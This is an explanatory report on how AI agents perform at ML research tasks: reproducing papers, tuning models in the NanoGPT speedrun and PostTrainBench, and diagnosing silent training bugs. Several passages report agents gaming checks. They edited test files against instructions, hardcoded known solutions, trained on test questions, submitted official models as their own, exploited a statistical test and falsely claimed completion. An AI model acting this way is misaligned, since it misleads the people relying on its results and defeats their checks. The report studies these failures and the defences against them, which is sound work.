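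The agent submits its code with a single script that should run everything. Starace and colleagues copied the submission to a fresh machine, ran the script and gave the logs and output files to a language model for grading. This stops an agent from getting credit for numbers it typed into a results file. An agent without a working script scores nothing for execution or results, however good its code is. The overall score is a weighted average of all the requirements.

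The scores fell steeply from code to execution to results.

| Who did the work | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| OpenAI o1, prevented from stopping early | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| The same o1 agent with 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Best of three human attempts, on three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score in the main experiment, 21.0%. Nearly all of that score came from code that the grader read and judged correct, and the agent earned almost no credit for working experiments.

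Some of the drop comes from the task itself, because a result can match only if the agent has written the right code and run it. The human participants, who had studied for PhDs in machine learning, also dropped from 72.4% on writing code to 8.9% on matching results. But their execution score was 28% of their code score, compared with 5% for Claude and 10% for o1 in its shorter runs. The human figures come from the best attempts on only three papers, so the gap between humans and agents is probably somewhat exaggerated.

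The agents did poorly partly because of how they used their time. Most models often stopped early, claiming that they had finished or had hit a problem they couldn't solve. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop and told the agent to work in small pieces, o1's overall score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, but Claude's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. Given more time, o1 wrote a lot of code in the first hour and then barely improved, while the human participants started slowly and overtook it after a day. The scripts that agents submitted ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, although the limit was 12 hours. Few full-sized training experiments finish that quickly, so many submissions probably contained only a small part of the original work.

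The code score may also overstate the agents' ability. The grader had no access to the logs when it assessed code, and it was least accurate on code requirements. Measured against human grades, its F1 score (which accounts for both false passes and missed ones) was 0.72 for code and 0.94 for results. Starace and colleagues released a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only the code. For o1, the correlation between scores on the two versions was only 0.48, so the code score accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score.

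These numbers describe models from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (December 2025) reported that GPT-5.2-Codex did better than any earlier OpenAI model on ten of the PaperBench papers, chosen because they needed less than 10 GB of outside data. OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 don't include PaperBench among their self-improvement tests, so they don't show whether the gap between writing code and running it has closed.

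It has probably narrowed, as the six-day runs suggest. OpenAI now uses tests in which an agent has to run whole experiments to score. In one, the agent has five hours and one GPU to improve a small language model. GPT-5.6 Sol was better than GPT-5.5 at carrying out experiments in that time.

### Missing files, broken commands and departures from the method

Some of the remaining failures are basic. In ML-Dev-Bench, the agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o often failed to create the required output files. Missing files still caused 10% of task failures for Claude Code with Opus 4.6 in MLOps-Bench. The GPT-5 agent in ResearchGym sometimes sent commands that didn't work, and Starace and colleagues found that o3-mini frequently struggled to use its tools.

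A failed command usually does little harm, because the agent sees the error and tries again. A missing results file is more serious, because nothing crashes when the agent forgets to save it. Both problems are easy to detect automatically, and a harness could keep the run open until every required file exists.

Agents sometimes remove an error by changing something they were told to leave alone. The Gemini agent in ML-Dev-Bench often edited the test files during debugging, despite explicit instructions not to. Newer models do this too. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding sessions with GPT-5.5, the model ignored limits on what it could change more often than GPT-5.4 did, although nearly all the extra misbehaviour was low-severity.

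Departures from the described method are the hardest problem for an agent to fix by repeatedly editing and running code, because they never produce an error message. Fei and colleagues found such departures in most of their runs.

A test that checks the code against the specification can supply the missing feedback. Suppose a pipeline scales a customer's age one way during training and another way at prediction time. The training run looks normal and the deployed model returns plausible numbers. A test that sends the same record through both paths and compares the outputs would fail, and the agent could fix the fault like any other visible error. MLOps-Bench is built around tests of this kind, but its agents never see them. In a research project, the agent would have to write such tests itself, and if it misunderstood the method, the tests could be wrong too.

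### Does a prepared environment make execution look easy?

Fei and colleagues' objection that benchmarks do the setup in advance applies to ML-Dev-Bench. Padigela and colleagues installed PyTorch and the other common libraries before the agents started. In one harness they also adapted the tools to capture long outputs and keep slow jobs running in the background. *FML-bench* (2025), a later benchmark, also criticises ML-Dev-Bench's performance tasks for relying on fixed starter files. Agents on ML-Dev-Bench therefore had little chance to fail at choosing compatible libraries or organising a project.

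Results from less tidy settings support the objection. In MLOps-Bench, import and library problems caused 34% of Codex's failures and 55% of the failures of Claude Code with Sonnet. In PaperBench, the agent's script had to work on a fresh machine, and execution scores were very low. PaperBench doesn't separate scripts that failed because of a missing library from scripts that never tried to run the experiment, so its scores don't show how much of the problem was setup.

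A better test would include setup in the task and score it separately. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), a survey of benchmarks, describes CSR-Bench, which partly does this. CSR-Bench gives the agent 100 code repositories, and a typical task includes installing the environment, fetching the data, and training and evaluating a model.

The main finding holds despite this objection, because most setup faults are visible errors, which agents fix well. A research group can also prepare an environment once and let agents use it for hundreds of experiments, so a benchmark that supplies a working environment fairly represents much real work. The objection is strongest for one-off projects, such as reproducing an old paper whose libraries have since changed.

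Some setup failures also have little to do with the model's ability. Codex blocks network access by default for security, so an agent may be unable to download a missing library. Partly for this reason, OpenAI lets users enable network access for a project, but this exposes the agent to malicious instructions and could leak credentials.

A research group can catch many of these faults by using PaperBench's procedure of copying the finished code to a clean machine and running it from a single script. This exposes missing files and any library the agent installed but did not list.

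## Tuning models against a measured score

Once a training program runs, an agent can try to improve the resulting model by changing a setting or part of the method, training again and checking whether the score went up. Agents have come closest to human experts in this part of research, and have beaten them on a few narrow tasks. But agents make much less progress once they have used up the known ways of improving a score, and they sometimes raise the score without improving the model.

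### Search driven by a score

In its simplest form, the search is a loop:

1. Propose a change to the training code, such as a higher peak learning rate.
2. Train the model briefly with the change.
3. Measure the result, for example the loss on held-out text.
4. Keep the change if the score improved, and otherwise restore the previous version.
5. Go back to step 1.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes one example, Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, which runs a loop like this on the training code of a small language model. Other harnesses keep several versions of the program at once. Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026) used one called AIRA-dojo in *AIRS-Bench*. It builds a tree of programs with three operations: Draft writes a first program, Debug repairs a program that fails, and Improve tries to raise the score of one that works. A search rule chooses which program to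 work on next. A greedy rule picks the best program so far, while other rules also try some less promising branches.

The loop lets an agent make up for weak judgement with many trials. Suppose an expert's ideas work 20% of the time and an agent's ideas work 2% of the time. In ten trials, the expert has an 89% chance of finding at least one improvement (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The agent needs about 110 trials for the same chance, which would take a little over nine hours at five minutes per trial, or about 23 days at five hours per trial.

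The score also has to be trustworthy. Suppose the agent tests 1,000 changes, of which 20 help, and 5% of the useless ones wrongly pass the test. The agent will keep 49 useless changes along with the 20 good ones. It can even raise its score by rerunning the same method until it has a lucky run. With an accurate score, the agent doesn't have to predict which changes will help or understand why they do.

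### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) as efficiently as possible. On one of its tracks, entrants can change only the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) and related settings, such as the learning-rate schedule and the initial weights. The score is the number of training steps the model needs to reach a fixed loss.

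Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents, Codex running GPT-5.5 and Claude Code running Opus 4.7, that worked on this track for two weeks. Together they did about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours. Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 to 2,950, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

The agents relied heavily on human work. Human entrants overtook both agents before the final stage, and the agents regained the lead by building on public submissions. Opus 4.7's winning recipe used Contra-Muon, a human contributor's modification of the popular optimiser Muon. Claude Code found it only because a restart led it to look at new submissions. People also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check progress, but sometimes to restart an agent, stop it from breaking the rules or move it away from a method it had focused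 on for too long.

In August, the company repeated the experiment without internet access. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs with 18 models, each on a machine with eight H200 GPUs. The agents started from a tuned baseline that needed 3,290 steps, and they knew only that a better method existed. By then, the best claimed human result was 2,600 steps. These are six of the models' best results:

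| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days of work | Share of the gap to 2,600 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1% |

No model matched the best human result, but Fable 5 came fairly close using only knowledge from its training. The smaller differences in the table mean little, because two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours. The table also doesn't show how well a typical run would do, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one.

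GPT-5.5 did much worse in August, without internet access, than in May, which suggests that access to human submissions had helped it a lot. But the August run was also far shorter and had to pass a stricter test, which may explain part of the drop.

Almost all the models had similar ideas, but the best ones tested them more carefully. After adding a change, they removed older parts of the recipe to see whether those still helped, and they retried ideas that had failed earlier. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record because a new normalisation step had made them useless. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that each made the score worse alone but improved it together. A simple loop that kept or discarded one change at a time would have rejected both changes.

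The agents in May mostly added parts and used only about 5% of their runs to remove them, although one thorough round of pruning and retuning saved Opus 4.7 about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human baseline. The agents also tested some new optimisers without first adjusting the learning rate, so they may have discarded good ideas.

An agent can also use a reliable score to correct a mistaken theory. The Muon optimizer adjusts each weight update to be roughly equally strong in every direction. Kimi K3 ran a simulation to find settings that would make the strengths almost exactly equal. When it tried them in training, the loss was slightly worse, at 3.2890 compared with 3.2868, and K3 revised its hypothesis. K3's original reasoning was plausible, so it would have had little reason to doubt that reasoning without the training run.

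It is hard to estimate how much human work it would take to match these results. On the contest's small track, METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, but the records leave out failed attempts. METR also cautions that training a model this small may be very different from training one with more than 100 billion parameters. In a later analysis, METR (2026) writes that AI contributions to such contests are difficult to compare with human effort.

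### Post-training a small language model

A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training turns it into a model that follows instructions and answers questions. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100 GPU to post-train a model. Each agent received one of four small base models and one of seven target tests. It had to find or make training data, write the training code and submit a trained model. It could measure the model's progress on the test but was not allowed to train on the test's questions.

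In one run, Opus 4.5 trained the base version of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, to write short Python functions. The base model solved none of the 20 problems in a first check. The agent started training on 203,178 examples, but the job timed out after almost six hours, 38% of the way through. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished training, and the model scored 28.7% on 150 problems. A final round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The agent's calls to Opus 4.5 cost $4.62.

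In the condensed record of that run, the agent completed only two rounds of training. It recovered well from the timeout, but the mistake had used more than half its time. An agent in the speedrun could make the same kind of mistake hundreds of times and still have thousands of trials left.

The best agent overall was Claude Code with Opus 4.6. The table compares the models it trained with the base models and with the versions that the models' developers post-trained. The few-shot column gives the base models' scores when the prompt included worked examples.

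| Test | Base model, standard prompt | Base model, few-shot prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Medical dialogue (HealthBench) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
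| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

Opus 4.6 tripled the base models' average, but its entire lead over the few-shot prompt comes from function calling, which requires a model to write a correctly formatted command for another program. That test counts for only about 7% of the average, but Opus 4.6 beat the few-shot prompt on it by enough to add 5.5 points, slightly more than the total lead of 5.1. On the other six tests combined, ten hours of work by the best agent did no better than putting a few examples in the prompt. Any run caught using test questions received the base model's score, which probably lowered Opus 4.6's result for Python functions and so slightly understated its overall performance.

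Base models often score below their ability because they give answers in the wrong format. One scored 8.5% on the science test, where random guessing would give 25%. An agent can fix this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of properly formatted answers. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent could reach an average score of about 30% mainly through this method.

Agents beat the official versions in a few cases. On function calling, GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma 3 4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's version, and an agent brought SmolLM3 to 91%, compared with 84% for the official version. But the official models also have to hold conversations, write code and behave safely, while the agents trained theirs for a single test. These results show that an agent can specialise a small model with few resources, which is much easier than building a good general-purpose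 one.

Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, although they could use any method. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and learns from whether they are correct. Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Agents often wrote several versions of their training script, sometimes as many as ten, but they usually changed the data, formatting or settings rather than the method. Rank and colleagues think agents will probably need reinforcement learning, training data from stronger models or entirely new methods to match the official versions.

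Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9% on the benchmark, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% about six months later. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several later systems that improved results by organising the agent's search for data or its training steps.

### From hours of progress to days

In RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, agents and human experts worked on the same seven research-engineering problems. The agents scored higher when both had two hours, but the experts were slightly ahead with eight hours and well ahead with 32. The agents probably applied the obvious improvements quickly and then had few good ideas left.

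Later agents also levelled off. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that the GPT-5 agent in ResearchGym stopped improving after about nine hours. In PostTrainBench, Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours. Many PostTrainBench agents ended their runs even earlier. Sonnet 4.5 typically stopped working after two or three hours, although agents that worked longer tended to score higher. Rank and colleagues abandoned a 20-hour version of the test because agents often stopped before ten hours.

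The strongest models can now make progress for days. In the August speedrun, Fable 5 cut 280 steps in its first 24 hours and another 284 over the next week or so. Weaker models still levelled off early. Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, reached 3,240 steps after a day and cut only eight more over nearly three more days.

MLE-bench, from 2024, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the best model on a supplied dataset. By 2025, according to Rank and colleagues, agents with advanced harnesses had reached medal level in up to 47% of those competitions. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, from 2025, used 19 records from the NanoGPT contest. Each task gave the agent the previous record's training script, and sometimes a description of the next improvement. Even with these hints, the best agents recovered only 46% of the human speedup.

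Prime Intellect cites a less favourable recent speedrun test by Intology, a company that builds AI research systems. Agents had about 2.7 days on a machine with eight H100 GPUs and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. The two tests use different time limits and measures of progress, so 10% and 82% aren't directly comparable. But the difference shows how much the estimate depends on which human work the agent has to match.

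Anthropic has reported even larger gains on an internal task in which an agent speeds up the code that trains a small model, with the speedup rising from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. The task is nearly ideal for score-driven search because running time is easy to measure and the work needs only a CPU machine. The speedup also depends on how slow the original code was, so a 52-fold gain here doesn't mean an agent could make a well-optimised training system 52 times faster.

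### When the known recipes run out

In one phase of the May speedrun, Prime Intellect tested the limits of this kind of search by letting the agents pursue only ideas that passed a novelty check. The contest and the score were the same as before, and the agents could still run experiments competently, but they failed to improve the baseline. When the company removed the restriction, the agents went back to combining and tuning published methods and set new records.

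None of the August runs, including Fable 5's, produced a fundamentally new method either. Prime Intellect is unsure whether this is a limit of the models or a result of the speedrun setup. Human entrants also borrow from each other, and a contest that rewards small savings may discourage risky ideas. But under the same scoring rule, some people contributed new methods, including the Contra-Muon modification that Opus 4.7 used in its record.

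AIRS-Bench has a wider range of tasks. Its 20 tasks, which Lupidi and colleagues took from 17 machine-learning papers, include text classification, predicting the properties of molecules and forecasting time series. The agent gets the data and a way of measuring success, but no starting code. One task is to build a model that rates how closely two sentences are related in meaning. The score is the correlation between the model's ratings and the correct ones, and the best published result was 0.854. The agents had 24 hours and one GPU per task. They beat the best published result on four tasks and fell short on the other 16.

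The agents may not have invented anything in their four successes. Some of their winning solutions combined existing approaches effectively. Agents could also use pretrained models, which in some cases may have been better than those available when the original paper came out. But Lupidi and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are much weaker than those in the August speedrun, so current agents would probably beat more of the published results.

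ResearchGym leaves out each paper's own method, so the agent has to supply the missing idea, though it can run the scoring script at any time. The GPT-5 agent succeeded in one of 15 runs, with a result 11.5% better than the baseline. That result also beat the original paper's method for explaining what a model based its time-series predictions on. With so few runs, the true success rate could be under 1% or as high as about 30%. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

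A shortage of ideas can't fully explain the low scores in ResearchGym. A subtask counted as complete if the agent produced valid results, even if they showed no improvement, yet the GPT-5 agent completed only 26.5% of them. For nearly three-quarters of the subtasks, it had no valid score to compare with the baseline or guide its next attempt. The restricted speedrun is better evidence about new ideas because its agents had already shown that they could carry out the experiments.

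In all these tasks, someone other than the agent had already decided what to measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* argues that agents can't use this kind of search to decide which hypotheses to study or what evidence would settle a question. An agent could run thousands of trials on a learning-rate schedule without finding out whether the schedule was worth studying.

### Raising the score without doing the work

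A search that keeps whatever raises the score will also keep grader-fitting tricks. Fei and colleagues describe an AutoResearchEval task on differential equations, in which an agent had to train a model on solved examples so that it could predict solutions for new inputs. For one equation, the instructions mentioned the exact solution, sin(πx). The agent checked that this function was zero at both ends of the interval, as the equation required, and submitted a program that calculated it for each test point instead of training a model.

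The agent also solved a second equation mathematically, using a known starting condition and again no data. Its mathematics was correct in both cases, so the formulas give the right values for these two functions. But the task was about learning solutions from data, and the submitted formula would be useless for an equation whose solution nobody had written down.

Another of Fei and colleagues' cases is harder to judge. The agent had to search for a pattern of operations that would reduce errors in a quantum computer. Its program could run a real search, but only if the user changed a setting, which the grader never did. By default, the program returned a stored answer, as the agent explained in the code's documentation. That answer had probably come from an earlier run of the search. Fei and colleagues still judged the submission invalid because the program did no searching when it was graded.

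PostTrainBench had more obvious cases and gives some idea of how often they occur. A language-model judge checked each run's code for test questions in the training data and for forbidden models. In one set of newly evaluated agents, it raised 23 flags for contaminated data, 12 of them for Opus 4.6 in 84 runs. A comment in one of Opus 4.6's scripts identified a training example as an exact copy of a numbered test question. In another case, Opus 4.6 added a suffix to the names of the test functions but left the problems unchanged. Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of a model after its own training attempts produced garbage.

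Some contamination may have been accidental. The function-calling test is available online with its questions in a section labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on them for three of the four base models. The same agent reached 89% on this test. That score presumably came from a run that passed the judge's check, since runs that the judge caught received the base model's score, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can miss cases.

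They also suggest that more capable agents break the rules more often, because Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags. The evidence for this is thin, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest average, at 21.6%, and no flags.

Limiting what an agent can access or change seems to help. In the August speedrun, an agent could claim a record only after eight training runs with seeds it couldn't change. A script it couldn't edit then compared the average loss with a target slightly stricter than the official one. Prime Intellect adopted these rules after agents in earlier runs had exploited the number of samples to pass the statistical test. A separate monitor audited every run hourly, and the company switched it off after hundreds of reports showed no cheating. The agents in PostTrainBench, by contrast, had full internet access and could download the test questions.

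The agent in the differential-equation task left the grading code alone and used a sentence in its instructions that revealed the solution, so a locked scoring script would not have stopped it. To catch this, the grader would have to run the submitted method on a new equation whose solution the instructions didn't reveal.

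## Diagnosing runs that fail without an error message

An agent that tunes a model relies on the score. If the code that produces the score is faulty, the search still runs and the score may still improve, but it no longer measures the right thing. To diagnose such a failure, the agent has to notice that a plausible result is wrong, find the cause and test whether it explains the problem. Agents do this less reliably than they fix visible errors, though they do much better when they have a trusted result for comparison.

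Diagnosing failed training runs is slow for people too. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a production platform where engineers took an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose a training failure escalated to them. It also cites a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in deep-learning frameworks, 24.3% of which produced wrong results without a crash.

### A worked example: the wrong constants

Suppose an agent trains a network to sort photographs into ten classes. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Before a photograph reaches the network, the code normalises it, which means subtracting a typical pixel value and dividing by a typical spread. For a pixel value x between 0 and 1, the code calculates

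- z = (x − 0.45) / 0.25 for training images
- z′ = (x − 0.50) / 0.50 for validation images

The training constants come from the dataset, and the validation constants are defaults left over from another project. Since x = 0.45 + 0.25z, the second formula gives z′ = 0.5z − 0.1. Each validation image therefore reaches the network slightly too dark and with half the correct contrast. The program finishes and the training loss falls normally. The network can still recognise most of the validation images, so accuracy on them ends at 87%, when correct code would have given 91%.

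The agent can notice the problem only if it expects a score near 91%, perhaps from a published result or an earlier run. Otherwise, 87% looks respectable.

A researcher who expected 91% would think of several explanations and start with the cheapest tests.

| Hypothesis | Cheapest test | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| The network is still in training mode during validation, so it randomly switches off some of its units | Print the mode just before scoring | The mode is correct |
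| The two sets number their classes differently | Calculate accuracy for each class | Every class is a few points low, while a swapped pair would be near zero |
| The validation photographs are mislabelled | Look at 50 of them | The labels are right |
| The network has memorised the training images (overfitting) | Score the saved network on training images, using the validation code | Accuracy is 93%, compared with 97% for the same images with the training code's constants |
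| The two sets go through different preparation | Send one photograph through both paths and compare the numbers | The spread of pixel values is 1.0 on one path and 0.5 on the other |
| The run had an unlucky seed | Train twice more with new seeds | Accuracy is 86.8% and 87.3% |

The last test is left until the end because it is the only one that needs new training. An agent that already knows how much results vary by chance can run it earlier. The overfitting test is the most informative of the other tests. The model should score equally well on memorised images through both paths, so the four-point drop suggests that the problem is in the validation code rather than the photographs.

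Comparing one photograph on both paths then locates the difference, but it doesn't show that the difference accounts for all four missing points. To test that, the agent should correct the two validation constants, change nothing else and score the saved network again. If accuracy rises to 91%, the difference accounts for the whole gap. If it rises only to 89%, there is probably a second fault. The agent doesn't have to retrain the network, because the training images were correct, but it should reconsider any choice it made using the faulty scores, such as which learning rate to keep.

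The loss curves would not have distinguished this fault from overfitting. The training loss falls because nothing is wrong with the training, and the validation loss also falls but levels off higher than it should. An agent that looked only at the curves might start randomly varying the contrast of the training images, a standard remedy for overfitting. This would make the network less sensitive to contrast and could raise validation accuracy to 89% without fixing the fault, and a loop that accepts any change that raises the score would then keep it.

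Reading the code might reveal the two sets of constants, but they could be in separate files, and each would look reasonable alone. A configuration file could also override one of them at run time. The agent would also find deliberate differences between the two paths, such as random cropping of training images. Reading the code gives the agent a list of possible causes, but it has to run something to find out which one matters.

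### OpenAI-Proof Q&A

OpenAI has tested its models on diagnosis with OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a set of 20 problems from its own research and engineering work. Each problem took an OpenAI team more than a day to solve, hence the name, and delayed a major project by at least a day. Some affected the outcome of large training runs.

The agent works in an isolated container with access to the code and the files from the original runs. It has to diagnose and explain the problem, which might be an unexpected drop in performance, a strange training metric or a subtle bug. OpenAI reports the results as pass@1 but doesn't say how the grader decides whether a diagnosis is correct, or whether a partly correct one receives partial credit.

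The scores are very low.

| Model | Score on OpenAI-Proof Q&A |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | About the same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8.33% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | No more than 8.33% |
| GPT-5.5 | No more than 5.8% |
| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | No score |

The first row comes from the December 2025 card, in which OpenAI described the two Codex models as on par. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI named GPT-5.2-Codex the highest scorer on the test. The limit for GPT-5.5 follows from its own card, where GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of three models.

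These numbers are too coarse to rank the models or to show that newer ones have become worse at diagnosis. With one attempt at each of the 20 questions, every score would be a multiple of 5%, so OpenAI must have averaged several attempts or given partial credit. The two published scores would fit 10 and 7 successes in 120 attempts, which is six attempts per question. Repeated attempts measure an agent's performance on these 20 questions more precisely, but they add little information about other problems. If an agent solved two of the 20 questions, its true success rate on similar questions could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

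OpenAI dropped the test in July 2026 after a review found that some problems could not be solved under the test conditions, but it didn't say how many. If half of the problems were unsolvable, GPT-5.2-Codex would have solved about 17% of the rest, which is still low. Because the problems are internal to OpenAI, outsiders can't check whether the files contained enough evidence for a diagnosis, or whether the grader rejected reasonable alternative explanations.

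OpenAI still uses its separate set of 41 research bugs, on which models do much better. GPT-5.5 scored 50.5% in April and GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% in September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI nevertheless places Astra below its indicative threshold for High capability, a level it equates with a strong mid-career research engineer.

The 41 bugs were probably easier than the 20 problems, because some took an experienced researcher only hours to fix. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the bugs were silent. When it examined how GPT-5.5's success varied with the length of a problem, it counted any help that would let the researcher make progress again as a success, including a partial explanation. An agent can provide that kind of help without finding the full cause.

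### Giving agents tests to run

An agent with a terminal can already run any test in the worked example's table, but it has to think of the test first. Ready-made tests can help, and *MLToolBench* supplies 67 tools that inspect data, check code or examine the results of an experiment. Seven are for general use, and the other 60 are for particular kinds of data, such as tables, images or text.

In one of the motivating cases, which resembles the worked example, an agent had a weak model for graph data and switched to a more complicated network without checking whether the input features were normalised. In another, the agent accepted a validation score as an improvement although one class was much more common than the rest. It should have compared the score with that of a model that always predicts the common class.

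The project tested agents ten times on each of 25 tasks. A run succeeded if it beat the starting model by more than 10% and by more than a small fixed amount. In both conditions below, the agent could edit files and run code.

| Agent | Without diagnostic tools | With diagnostic tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 65.2% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.8% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.4% | 35.6% |
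| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, trained to use the tools | 51.2% | 69.2% |

The tools did not help the first three agents. Their scores changed by one to four points, which could easily be chance. Gemini scored much higher, at 74.4%, when it also received hints about which tools to call and how to respond to different results. The hints drew on the task's solution, so they may have revealed something about the answer. Still, Gemini had the same tools without the hints, so the difference suggests that its main difficulty was choosing a test and acting on the result.

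Qwen's training began with examples of Gemini using the tools with hints. It then practised on 80 synthetic tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewarded successful runs. A reward at the end of a run doesn't show which earlier test was useful, so the project added a reward for each tool call. It calculates how much more likely a fixed copy of the model would be to make that call if it had seen a summary of a correct solution:

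reward for a call = average over its tokens of log [ q(token | history, solution) / q(token | history) ]

Here q is the probability that the model assigns to each token, or piece of text, and the history includes everything before the call. If the solution was to normalise the features, adding the summary to the input should make a call that checks their scale more likely. The call therefore earns a positive reward, even though it doesn't improve the model trained on those features. The agent being trained is never given the summary.

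To find out whether the trained agents used the results of their tests, the project hid the tools' outputs from them. The agent trained with the extra reward then succeeded in 37 fewer runs out of 250, a drop of 14.8 percentage points. When the project only reworded the outputs, it succeeded in two fewer runs. An agent trained on final outcomes alone also called diagnostic tools, but its success hardly depended on the outputs, and hiding them lowered its success rate by just 1.6 points. The two agents didn't make the same calls or reach the same situations, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

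The benefits partly carried over to unfamiliar data. On ten tasks with new data sources or prediction targets, training raised Qwen's success rate with the tools from 31% to 48%. But agents score well on the benchmark by producing a better model, which they can sometimes do without finding what was wrong with the first one. The results therefore show that agents can learn to use tests, but not how often they diagnose a problem correctly.

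### Checking each part of a training run

Plumbline, a system that Amazon uses in production, checks the training of large language models one part at a time against a trusted reference. An agent chooses which checks to run and in what order, but fixed rules determine whether each one passes.

Plumbline's checks work at three levels. Lifecycle checks cover the steps around the training calculation, such as preparing the data, loading the model, and saving and exporting it. Many of these steps have one correct output, so Plumbline requires an exact match. To test the export, for example, it trains for one step with a learning rate of zero. The weights should not change, so any difference between the exported model and the original indicates a fault. Architecture checks compare a single training step with the same step in an independent implementation of the model. Convergence checks run the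 whole model for longer to detect instability.

The architecture check has to allow for rounding. For each part of the network, Plumbline compares the gradient g, which determines the weight update, with the reference gradient g_ref:

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

It also measures how much s varies between two identical runs (F₁) and how much the reference changes at lower numerical precision (F₂). The check fails if s is more than four times the larger of these, so if F₁ were 1% and F₂ were 2%, the limit would be 8%. In one real fault, some weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash received eight times the correct gradient when eight GPUs shared each layer. For those weights alone, s would be 700%.

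The reference must not share the fault of the run being checked, or both will give the same wrong answer. Wen and colleagues cite a case in which comparing results from a CPU and a GPU missed 30 of 31 silent bugs. They therefore take their references from sources such as the model's official release or a separate recalculation.

Plumbline found 61 problems in tests of five models on three training frameworks, and 32 of them were silent. This table shows which part of the process found each problem first.

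| Found first by | Silent problems | Other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle checks | 23 | 3 |
| Architecture checks | 6 | 4 |
| Reading the code while preparing the checks | 2 | 2 |
| Convergence checks on whole runs | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 32 | 29 |

Watching whole runs worked well for finding faults that stopped or stalled training, but very poorly for finding silent ones. At least 16 of the silent faults occurred in runs that passed their convergence checks.

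One of these came from loading gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight model. The loading code swapped the rows and columns of 32 matrices. The matrices were square, so their shapes still matched and the program raised no error. The loss began at 17.08, compared with 1.48 for a correct load, but it then fell smoothly. The convergence check passed because it tests whether the loss is stable and has no expected value to compare it with. The agent found the fault by reading the code, and the architecture check confirmed it.

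Another fault left most of the model untrained. The framework stored the weights in a 16-bit format that has only a few digits of precision. For weights near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, while a typical update at the run's learning rate is around 0.000005, so rounding returns the weight to its old value. In the run, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed stayed the same, but the loss looked normal.

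When a check fails, the agent traces the fault from the whole run down to a group of GPUs, then to a component, an operation and finally a line of code. At each level it runs the least resource-intensive test that could rule out its current hypothesis. It then repeats the failed job with one change to confirm the cause. This is the same procedure as in the worked example, on a much larger scale.

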